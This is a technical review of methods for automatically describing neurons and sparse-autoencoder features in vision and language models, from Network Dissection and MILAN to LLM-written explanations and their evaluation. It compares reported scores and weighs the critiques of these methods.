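A neuron in a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so its activations form a coarse map of where it responds. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) checked whether that map matches a concept people have a word for. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

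For each neuron, they kept the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these regions with the regions labelled for each concept, using the intersection over union across the whole dataset:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size need to overlap by only about 8%.

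Bau and colleagues also gave a reason to label single neurons. They rotated a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved the layer's information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. At least in this layer, single neurons match human concepts much better than random mixtures of neurons do.

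The automatic labels were less convincing than labels written by people. Crowd workers looked at 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For neurons that people could interpret, the workers accepted the automatic label 37% of the time in AlexNet's first layer and 71% in its fifth. They accepted labels written by people 82% of the time in the first layer and 91% in the fifth.

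Part of the gap comes from Broden's list of concepts. A neuron that responds to something missing from the list gets a poor match or no label. For example, one neuron that a person described as "horizontal lines" was labeled "crosswalk". A list of single concepts also can't express relations, such as a neuron responding to grass only when animals are nearby.

### Training a model to write the description

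In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) found a neuron that responds to just that kind of grass. Their system, MILAN, learns from people's descriptions of neurons, much as the BERT classifier learned from attention maps that people had sorted, but MILAN outputs a phrase instead of a category.

MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each masked to show where the neuron fired. The seed set covers about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Four are classifiers, made by training AlexNet and the deeper ResNet152 separately on ImageNet (photographs of objects) and Places365 (photographs of scenes). Two are versions of BigGAN, which generates images. The last is DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels.

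For each neuron, three crowd workers who had passed a short test each wrote a one-sentence description. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, so all 60,000 took about 500 hours and cost about $4,800 in pay.

Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on these descriptions. The first is a captioning model, which estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would write description d for the set of masked images E. A separate, fixed image classifier turns each masked image into a vector, and the captioning model writes a phrase word by word from the 15 vectors. The second is a language model that sees only the text and estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any neuron at all. MILAN takes 50 likely candidates from the first model and chooses the one with the highest value of

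log p(d|E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The second term favours specific descriptions because people rarely use them for other neurons. Suppose a neuron's images all show dogs' noses. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Description | Probability given these images | Probability for any neuron | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
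| animals | 0.06 | 0.02 | −2.81 | −2.03 | 1.10 |
| dog noses | 0.05 | 0.0002 | −3.00 | **−1.29** | 5.52 |
| wet spaniel nostrils | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −4.14 | 6.91 |

With λ = 0, the vague "animals" scores highest because it is the most likely description given the images. With λ = 0.2, "dog noses" scores highest. It is a hundred times rarer than "animals" in general, which makes up for being up to 2.5 times (100 to the power of 0.2) less likely given the images. With λ = 1, rarity counts so much that a strange phrase scores highest even though it hardly fits the images. Hernandez and colleagues chose a small λ because the full penalty also discourages common words like "the" and makes the phrases ungrammatical.

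### Scores on other networks

To test whether MILAN works on neurons that nobody has described, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on part of the seed set and compared its descriptions of the remaining neurons with the human ones, using BERTScore. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word of both descriptions into a vector that reflects its meaning in context, so MILAN gets credit for "car" when the human wrote "automobile". Precision is the average similarity between each word in MILAN's description and its closest match in the human one. Recall is the average similarity between each word in the human description and its closest match in MILAN's. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

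Raw BERTScores are high even for unrelated sentences, so users often rescale them to put unrelated pairs near 0. One baseline's very low scores suggest that Hernandez and colleagues did this too. With or without rescaling, a score of 0.35 measures resemblance, not the share of descriptions that are right. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, mistakenly treat the score as such a share when they put the accuracy of these labellers on a new network at about 30%.

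The table gives the scores for each network, with the agreement between its human annotators on the same measure.

| Network | Neurons described | Agreement between people | MILAN, trained on 90% of the same network | MILAN, trained on the other six networks | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
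| ResNet152, ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 | 0.49 | – | – |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 | 0.52 | – | – |
| DINO, ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 | – | 0.34 | – |

On the four classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 without training on any neurons from the network being described, against 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Choosing descriptions by p(d|E) alone gave 0.27 to 0.34, so the second term helped. For three of the four, MILAN scored almost as well as when it was trained on neurons from the same network, probably because the seed set was larger. For ResNet152 on Places365, for example, the other six networks supply about 16,400 neurons, compared with 3,500 in 90% of the network itself. The labeller's training data also included the same architecture trained on the other dataset.

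MILAN's captioning model always takes 15 masked images as input and reads nothing from inside the network it labels. The move from convolutional networks to the vision transformer, where the score is 0.34, is therefore a harder test only if the transformer's neurons pick out different kinds of image region. Sammani and Deligiannis blame the low transfer scores on differences between the networks' internal features, but these can't be the direct cause because the captioning model doesn't read those features. Their broader complaint, that a trained labeller is really an image captioner, is true of MILAN. Two neurons with the same images and masks get the same description, even if their networks use them differently.

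Hernandez and colleagues also trained MILAN on one kind of network and tested it on another. It scored 0.27 when trained on image generators and tested on classifiers, the lowest score of all the tests, and 0.34 in the other direction. They conclude that going from generators to classifiers is harder. But generator neurons are easier to describe even when MILAN is trained and tested on the same network. Those scores, weighted by the number of neurons, average 0.51 for generators and 0.34 for classifiers. Compared with these averages, the score drops by 0.17 when MILAN moves to generators and by only 0.07 when it moves to classifiers.

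The remaining tests are hard to interpret because the size of the seed set changes too. Training on the two AlexNets and testing on the two ResNets gave 0.28, and the reverse gave 0.35, but the ResNets supplied three times as many training neurons.

### Why MILAN agrees with people more than they agree with each other

People's descriptions of the same neuron matched each other with a BERTScore of only 0.17 to 0.27. MILAN scored higher on every network, so it seems to describe neurons better than the people whose annotations it was trained on.

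One reason is that people often describe different aspects of the same images. For one AlexNet neuron, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three could be right, but they share few words. If a model output "thin lines", that description would match two of them fairly well but be less specific than any of them.

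MILAN's descriptions do tend to be short and use common words. They average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's, and use about 1,000 distinct words, where people used 4,600. Adjectives make up 20% of the words in MILAN's descriptions and 9% in people's. A short phrase of common words has few words that could fail to match, which helps precision. But brevity should also hurt recall, so it may not explain the gap on its own.

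There is also a purely statistical reason why a model that has learned the typical answer would be closer to each person than they are to one another. Suppose the descriptions were numbers, and each person's answer was the typical answer plus an independent error with variance σ². Two people's answers would then differ with variance 2σ², but each would differ from the typical answer with variance only σ². However, if all three workers overlook something in the images, the typical answer will omit it too.

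The scoring may add to the effect. Each neuron has three human descriptions, and Hernandez and colleagues don't state how they combined the three when scoring. The standard BERTScore software keeps the best match when given several references. If a description scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 against the three human descriptions, the average is 0.25 but the best match is 0.45. If the researchers scored MILAN by its best match and human descriptions by the average over pairs, this alone could produce a gap as large as the one they found.

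Across the six networks with both figures, the score for training on the same network also rises with human agreement (a correlation of about 0.83). The two ResNets are lowest on both. A low score may therefore mean that the images are hard to summarize, so it is weak evidence that the labeller has failed.

In *DeViL*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) trained newer captioning models on the same annotations. The average BERTScore over 13 transfer tests rose from 0.362 for MILAN to 0.381 for one model and 0.382 for another. But on CIDEr, which gives extra weight to distinctive words, the first model scored 25.1 and the second 33.7. BERTScore seems not to reflect much of the difference between a vague description and a precise one. All these measures compare a model's descriptions with those written by crowd workers, so a higher score means a closer imitation of the crowd workers.

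### Finding faces and removing text

Hernandez and colleagues call the transfer scores a sanity check. They argue that the real test of the labels is whether people can use them, and they give three applications.

In the first, they labelled the neurons of ResNet18, a smaller classifier, and ablated them in an order based on the wording of their descriptions. Compared with a random order, accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose descriptions were rich in adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as animals and vehicles. The adjective result is hard to interpret because those neurons are concentrated in the early layers, where damage affects all later layers. Comparing neurons within each layer would show whether the faster drop is due to the type of neuron or its position in the network.

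They suspected that neurons responding to several unrelated things make the network easy to fool. As an example, they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and the network classified the image as "amphibian". They read this as a confusion between vehicles and animals, caused by a neuron that MILAN had labelled with both. But the ImageNet class "amphibian" contains amphibious vehicles, so the classification was reasonable.

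The second application is an audit of 12 networks that other researchers had trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues labelled neurons in these networks and in their ordinary counterparts, searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected the matches by hand. They report 213 face neurons in the ordinary networks and 142 in those trained on blurred faces, so blurring removed only a third of them. Some of the remaining ones appeared to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces.

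This is a sensible way to use extended labels, because a person inspects each candidate before drawing a conclusion. Inspection removes false matches but can't recover face neurons whose descriptions lack the five words, so both counts may be too low. The ratio between them is accurate only if MILAN misses the same share of face neurons in both groups. The finding that blurring leaves some face neurons in place holds either way.

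In the third application, the team changed a network's behaviour. They trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. Of the 1,024 neurons they examined, 300 had MILAN descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these 300 alone to measure how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images, then removed them one after another, starting with the neuron whose removal had reduced accuracy least.

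Removing 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, which closes 44% of the gap. When the researchers ranked all neurons the same way but ignored the descriptions, the gain was below 1 point, so the descriptions carried information about what the neurons do. But the researchers chose the number 13 using the misleading images, which someone repairing a network in practice wouldn't have. Using only the validation images, they would have stopped at eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

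This ablation experiment is better evidence for a mechanism than any of the BERTScores, but it supports the label "text" for only a small group of the 300 neurons. MILAN seems to use that label freely. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) found that MILAN labelled 168 of 512 neurons "text" in one layer of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A newer method gave more specific descriptions for some of these neurons, such as text from video games. The label "text" was therefore probably often true for CLIP, but too broad to tell the neurons apart.

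### Testing descriptions on the neurons themselves

Hernandez and colleagues show several failures. MILAN described a neuron for brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and described another as "similar color patterns" when a person had labeled it "sea life". For a neuron that responds to crowds in sports pictures, it produced "athletes", which describes the surroundings of the highlighted region instead of the region itself. It also described only one of the two things that activate a polysemantic neuron, which responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

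Some failures come from gaps in the seed set. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) found that a version of MILAN trained only on networks for scenes did poorly on neurons for spiders, and one trained only on networks for objects labeled a bus neuron "vehicles". *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) likewise suggests that MILAN may have too few human descriptions to work well far from its training data.

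Oikarinen and Weng also tested the methods on neurons whose correct labels are known. Each neuron in the last layer of a classifier stands for one class, so its correct label is the class name. They measured how close each method's labels were in meaning to the class names, on a scale where 1 is identical. On ResNet-50, MILAN scored 0.28, Network Dissection 0.30, and their own method 0.53. Their method uses CLIP to compare a neuron's activations with 20,000 common words and needs no human descriptions of neurons. A second similarity measure put MILAN slightly ahead of Network Dissection, so those two are best regarded as tied. The test is somewhat unfair to MILAN because its annotators had described only neurons in earlier layers.

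*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a description predicts what activates the neuron. It gives the description to an image generator and compares the neuron's response to the generated pictures with its response to ordinary photographs. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance level. On last-layer neurons, the correct class names scored 0.98 or higher and random names scored a little under 0.5, which suggests that the test works.

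MILAN's descriptions scored 0.44 to 0.65 on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Descriptions from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored 0.73 to 0.96. INVERT picks the dataset label that best separates a neuron's high activations from its low ones. Kopf and colleagues note that MILAN often produces phrases like "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Some of the low scores are therefore due to the generator, though a description like "similar patterns" is also of little use to a reader.

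They also criticise the usual practice of judging descriptions by a neuron's top images, because these show only its strongest responses. Suppose a neuron fires only for poodles. Its 15 top images all show poodles, so the description "dogs" fits every one of them. If 10% of all images show dogs and 0.5% show poodles, the correlation between "contains a dog" and the neuron's activity is only 0.21, while for "contains a poodle" it is 1. MILAN's annotators saw only the top images, so they could not have detected this difference.

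Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured this correlation over the whole ImageNet validation set. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate which images each description applies to.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
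| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |

MILAN came last of the eight methods that give a single description. The vision transformer result is partly an artefact. MILAN takes a map of where a neuron fires as input, but the neurons in this test have only one value per image, so the researchers filled a map with that value. The ResNet-50 result doesn't have this problem.

MILAN was therefore clearly ahead of Network Dissection when descriptions were judged by their resemblance to human ones, but slightly behind when they were judged against the neuron's activity. The mismatch is even clearer for Compositional Explanations, which joins concepts from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not". Its clumsy formulas had BERTScores of only 0.01 to 0.03 in the original study, apparently because they didn't read like human descriptions. In the correlation test, it beat both MILAN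 and Network Dissection, with 0.140 on ResNet-50.

Each of these re-evaluations comes from a group with a competing method. A test that uses SigLIP and correlation also favours Linear Explanations, because that method learns from SigLIP's labels and is designed to explain the full range of activations. To check the ranking, Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers judge the images for the five best methods, and Linear Explanations stayed first. MILAN had scored too low to be included. Its poor results are still fairly convincing, because the tests use three different sources of evidence (class names, generated pictures and ordinary photographs).

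Most newer methods no longer train on human descriptions of neurons. *LINE* (2026), for example, generates images of concepts as part of the labelling. Its evaluation again uses the test by Kopf and colleagues.

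## Language models that write descriptions of neurons and features

By 2023, a general language model could read a handful of examples and describe what they had in common, a skill that MILAN had learned from 60,000 human annotations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to describe every neuron in the feed-forward layers (which alternate with the attention layers) of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each description by how well it predicted when the neuron fires, whereas MILAN's descriptions had been scored by their resemblance to what people wrote.

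### Explain, then simulate

GPT-4 plays two roles in this method. As the explainer, it sees texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. As the simulator, it sees only that explanation and a text, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the true activations a_i and the simulated ones s_i:

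r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √[ Σ (a_i − ā)² × Σ (s_i − s̄)² ]

Here is an invented case with one short text and three candidate explanations.

| Token | True activation | "days of the week" | "words about time" | "words about travel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| morning | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
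| **Score** | | **0.94** | **0.85** | **−0.39** |

For "days of the week", the formula gives 63 / √(66 × 67.5) = 0.94. The explanation scores highest even though it doesn't account for the weaker response to "morning". Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicted 3 for "Tuesday" instead of 9 would get the same score.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of seminar notes on the method, reports that the explainer's examples came from the 20 texts out of 50,000 that most activated the neuron. For scoring, Bills and colleagues mostly used a mixture of top-activating and random texts. A typical neuron fires so rarely that there would be hardly any activity to predict in a few random texts.

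According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8. The average score was about 0.15, a correlation at which the simulated activations account for only about 2% of the variation in the true ones. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply for larger models. Human contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. People tended to prefer explanations with higher scores, which is some evidence that the score measures something readers value.

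### Explainers trained on activations

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce trained one model to describe neurons and another, the simulator, to predict a neuron's activations from its description. They described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The simulator is a fine-tuned copy of that 8-billion-parameter model. One of its training examples pairs a description about deadlines with the text "Submissions are due September 1st" and the neuron's true activation at each token.

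To train the explainer, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The simulator scored each description on 20 top-activating texts and five random ones, none of which the explainer had seen. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the highest-scoring description directly. Choosing among several descriptions helps because their scores can differ widely. For one neuron, a description about technical information scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. For the final database, the trained explainer wrote 25 descriptions per neuron and the simulator chose the best. The whole run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, compared with about 24 cents per neuron for MILAN's three human descriptions.

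Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with those of a human expert, a coauthor who had outscored three other experts in a trial. The expert spent six hours on 100 neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score. On fresh texts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. But the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer tried 25, so some of the advantage comes from more attempts.

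Another part of the automated descriptions' advantage could come from the simulator. It was trained on descriptions by a similar explainer, so it may have learned associations between wordings and activations that a human reader wouldn't make. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that they only prompted, without training it for the task. The automated descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, but they did better than the human ones on 65 neurons instead of 75. The comparison shows that a cheap system can match one careful person at writing descriptions for this test, at least on these neurons.

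*SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, drops the example texts altogether. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, insert the feature's own direction vector into the explainer's activations, at a placeholder in a prompt that asks what the feature represents. The explainer has to be a version of the model under study, so that the vector has the right length. Training has two stages:

1. The explainer learns to imitate existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public platform for looking up features. GPT-4o-mini wrote these descriptions from activating texts.
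2. The explainer writes several candidates for each new feature, and another language model writes texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The researchers pair the best candidate with a weaker one and train the explainer to prefer the better of the two. They then repeat this stage with the improved explainer.

To compare methods, He and colleagues measured how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature ("generative accuracy"). They also used two tests from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). In the input test, a language model writes sentences that should activate the feature and neutral ones that should not, and the description passes if the first group activates the feature more on average. In the output test, researchers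 amplify the feature while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. A language model then tries to pick out the texts that match the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. These are the results for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Source of the description | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 49.0 | 69.3 |
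| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 71.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 |

Most of the improvement in generative accuracy doesn't require a trained explainer. Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4o-mini closes 89% of the gap between the first row and the last. SAEExplainer's reward also measures something close to generative accuracy, so a gain there is expected. The gain on the output test is more informative because the reward doesn't use the model's output. That gain is absent in one layer of Gemma-2-27B, where every method scored between 33% and 40%, little better than guessing.

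The reward also doesn't measure whether a description covers everything that activates the feature, only whether texts that fit the description can activate it. For one feature, GPT-4o-mini's description was about web development in general, and a text written from it produced no activation. SAEExplainer's description listed the programming language Dart, one of its libraries, a particular file, and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text that included all of these activated the feature more strongly than any text Neuronpedia had recorded. SAEExplainer's description was clearly better, but this result doesn't show which of the listed items matter.

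### What replaces the human labels

MILAN and the classifiers trained on BERT's attention maps learned from people's judgements, whereas Choi's explainer and the second stage of SAEExplainer learn from activations. In the latter two methods, no person defines the categories, and there is no seed set whose errors the labeller could inherit. People still influence the result, for example by wording the prompts and choosing which texts to run through the model.

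Researchers can use activations to check a description of when a neuron or feature fires, which they couldn't do with human labels. This check doesn't show what role the neuron or feature plays in the network's computation. With free text, researchers also lose the main benefit of a taxonomy, which is being able to count how many neurons or features are of each type. They would first have to decide, for example, whether "terms related to reinforcement learning" and "machine-learning jargon" describe one type or two.

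Simulation takes a lot of computation, and many researchers now use a simpler test, in which a language model or a person reads the description and then picks out the texts that activate the neuron or feature. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from its top-activating contexts and then uses only that description to sort 20 new texts, ten of which activate the neuron. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The study cites earlier work that found close agreement between such scores and people's assessments of how interpretable a neuron is. This agreement matters because a description that helps only another language model would be of little use to a researcher.

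### Descriptions built from the strongest examples

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of GPT-4's explanations. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences with words that fit the explanation and sentences with words that had activated the neuron.

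Only 64% of the words that fit an explanation activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit the explanation (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. One neuron explained as "days of the week" didn't activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence but did activate on a word in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can still get a top score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five top-activating texts, all of which contain "2000", and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the error would almost always go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues instead tested words that fit the explanation, which exposes this kind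 of error.

Relying on the strongest examples also causes the opposite error, in which a description leaves out things that the part responds to more weakly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower when the researchers tested descriptions only on random texts. SAE features still beat the alternatives, so including the strongest examples had inflated the scores but did not account for the SAE features' advantage. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on a neuron's weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

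Huang's test is strict, since any activation above zero counts as firing. Someone who cares only about strong responses could accept a lower recall. The low precision is harder to excuse, because over a third of the words an explanation covers produce no response at all. Huang and colleagues also found almost no relation between GPT-4's score and their F1 (a correlation of −0.1). However, all 300 neurons had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, which weakens this evidence, because a relation across the full range could easily disappear in such a narrow band.

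Researchers can reduce both errors by showing the explainer a wider range of examples. OpenAI's team raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Vague wording is harder to fix. Over 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Two people could agree on such a description but disagree about which activations it predicts. In a test on 2,000 features, He and colleagues found that features with very different direction vectors often received similar descriptions. Their measure of such collisions was 15.9% for GPT-4o-mini's descriptions and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's, so training on activations seems to make descriptions more specific.

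### Readable features in random networks

A high score might also reflect the text more than the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature.

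In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. They fell to about chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. This result suggests that random networks otherwise score well because each token gets the same starting vector every time. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on the word "serendipitous", for example. The description "the word 'serendipitous'" would be accurate and score well, even though training did not produce the feature.

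To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The trained and random models therefore contained different kinds of features, but the average description score did not reflect this difference.

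Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting value. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The directions could still move by up to 37 degrees, so they were only partly random, but the result again shows that little of the score depends on learning the right directions.

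The objection has limits. The scores did separate trained from random networks to some extent for the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores separated the two well. They also state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A description of a random network's feature can be true. The score measures how well a description fits the activations, so researchers also need a random baseline to show that the network learned the feature described.

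### What a feature does to the output

Nearly all these descriptions cover only the inputs that activate a neuron or feature. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could signal later layers to capitalise the next word or could count sentences. Its description and score would be the same in either case.

Bills and colleagues had a stronger test, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If D is the average change in the predicted probabilities, the score is

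1 − D(simulated activations) / D(average activation everywhere)

A perfect simulation scores 1 on the ablation test, and one no better than a constant scores 0. The test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score wouldn't show what the neuron does to the output, because the simulator can reproduce the activations on full stops without anyone knowing their effect.

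Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations identify neurons that affect a model's answers. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers chose neurons by their explanations and ran these swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the explanations had missed neurons that mattered. But the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that a neuron may be too small a unit for this test.

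In response, Gur-Arieh and colleagues based descriptions on how a feature affects the model's output. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, then lists the words that the feature promotes most. Another amplifies the feature and records which words become more likely. A language model then writes a description from either list. One feature, for example, activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war. A reader needs both facts to see that the feature is about trade wars and bidding wars.

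For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-based methods. The output-based methods did worse on the input test, and combining the sources usually worked best on both. The researchers also compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features by hand. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the two descriptions complemented each other, in another 23% the output-based one was more general, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so bad descriptions alone don't explain the differences.

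Output-based descriptions can help with "dead" features, which never activate on the usual texts. The researchers used prompts built from the words each feature promotes, and activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the main stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just the start-of-text marker and one word, so they show that a feature can activate but give little evidence of when it would in ordinary use.

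*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* similarly scores descriptions of a feature's effects and finds that this explains some features that input-based scoring misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that it also found a negative correlation between its score for effects and several input-based scores. If that holds generally, choosing the features with the best input descriptions would tend to select those whose effects are harder to describe.

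### Several meanings in one unit

The usual score can hide that a neuron is polysemantic. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on words about cricket and words about tax, each of which makes up 1% of tokens. A description that mentions only cricket has a correlation of 0.70 with the neuron's activity over all text. A vague description that covers both subjects but also fits 8% of other tokens has a correlation of 0.43. The cricket description therefore scores higher, even though it is only half right, and its score will be close to perfect if the texts that activate the neuron most all happen to be about cricket.

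*NeuronScope* (2026) argues that limiting each neuron to one description produces vague generalisations. It breaks the initial explanations into small components, groups these into separate meanings, and refines each description using the neuron's activations. This is sensible, but a longer list of meanings can always be made to fit the known examples better. The extra descriptions therefore need testing on new text.

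The alternative is to change the unit being described. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in activation space, each a weighted mixture of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. In layer 10, the directions they found scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for single neurons. *Sparse Transformer* changes the network itself, allowing only a few neurons to be active at once. In the text-sorting test, its neurons reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for neurons in an ordinary network and 0.67 for neurons in an ordinary network of the same width. Both approaches select for parts that are easy to describe, so they need the same random baselines as SAEs.

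SAE features were supposed to solve the problem, but they introduce another called feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a more general one on some inputs (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *C2R*). For example, a feature for words that start with S might fail to fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers it. SAE training encourages this because it penalizes using two features more than using one. The accurate description is "starts with S, except short and a few other words", but an explainer given only activating examples cannot discover the exceptions. *C2R* addresses this by changing how the SAE is trained, which seems the right place to fix it.

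### Reading labels from weights and circuits

All the methods that start from activating texts depend on which texts researchers choose. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to reduce this dependence with two methods, WeightLens and CircuitLens. Both use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a feed-forward layer does to its input instead of rebuilding activations. In a transcoder, the direct contribution of an earlier feature A to a later feature B is

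(activation of A) × (output vector of A · input vector of B)

Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed number that researchers can compute from the weights alone, and WeightLens uses such numbers to write a description in three steps:

1. It compares the feature's input vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with exceptionally high values, at least 4 standard deviations from the average in GPT-2.
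2. It finds earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their descriptions.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

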